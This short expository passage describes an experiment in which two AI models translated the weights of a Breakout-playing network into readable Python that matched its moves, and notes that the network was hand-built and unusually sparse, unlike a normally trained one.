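An opaque reader is more useful when it produces an explanation that others can check. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra and Opus 5.5 a network that plays the game Breakout and asked each to translate it into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code but not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested, and a person can read their strategy, which is to predict where the ball will land and move the paddle there. A verifier of the kind used for compact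 proofs could add a guarantee that stays valid even if the explanation it receives is wrong.

But Astra had written that Breakout network itself, by turning a strategy into weights. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, and its decision neurons acted as on-off switches. A network trained on the same game in the usual way has almost no zero weights, and it contains no program that someone designed and a reader could recover.
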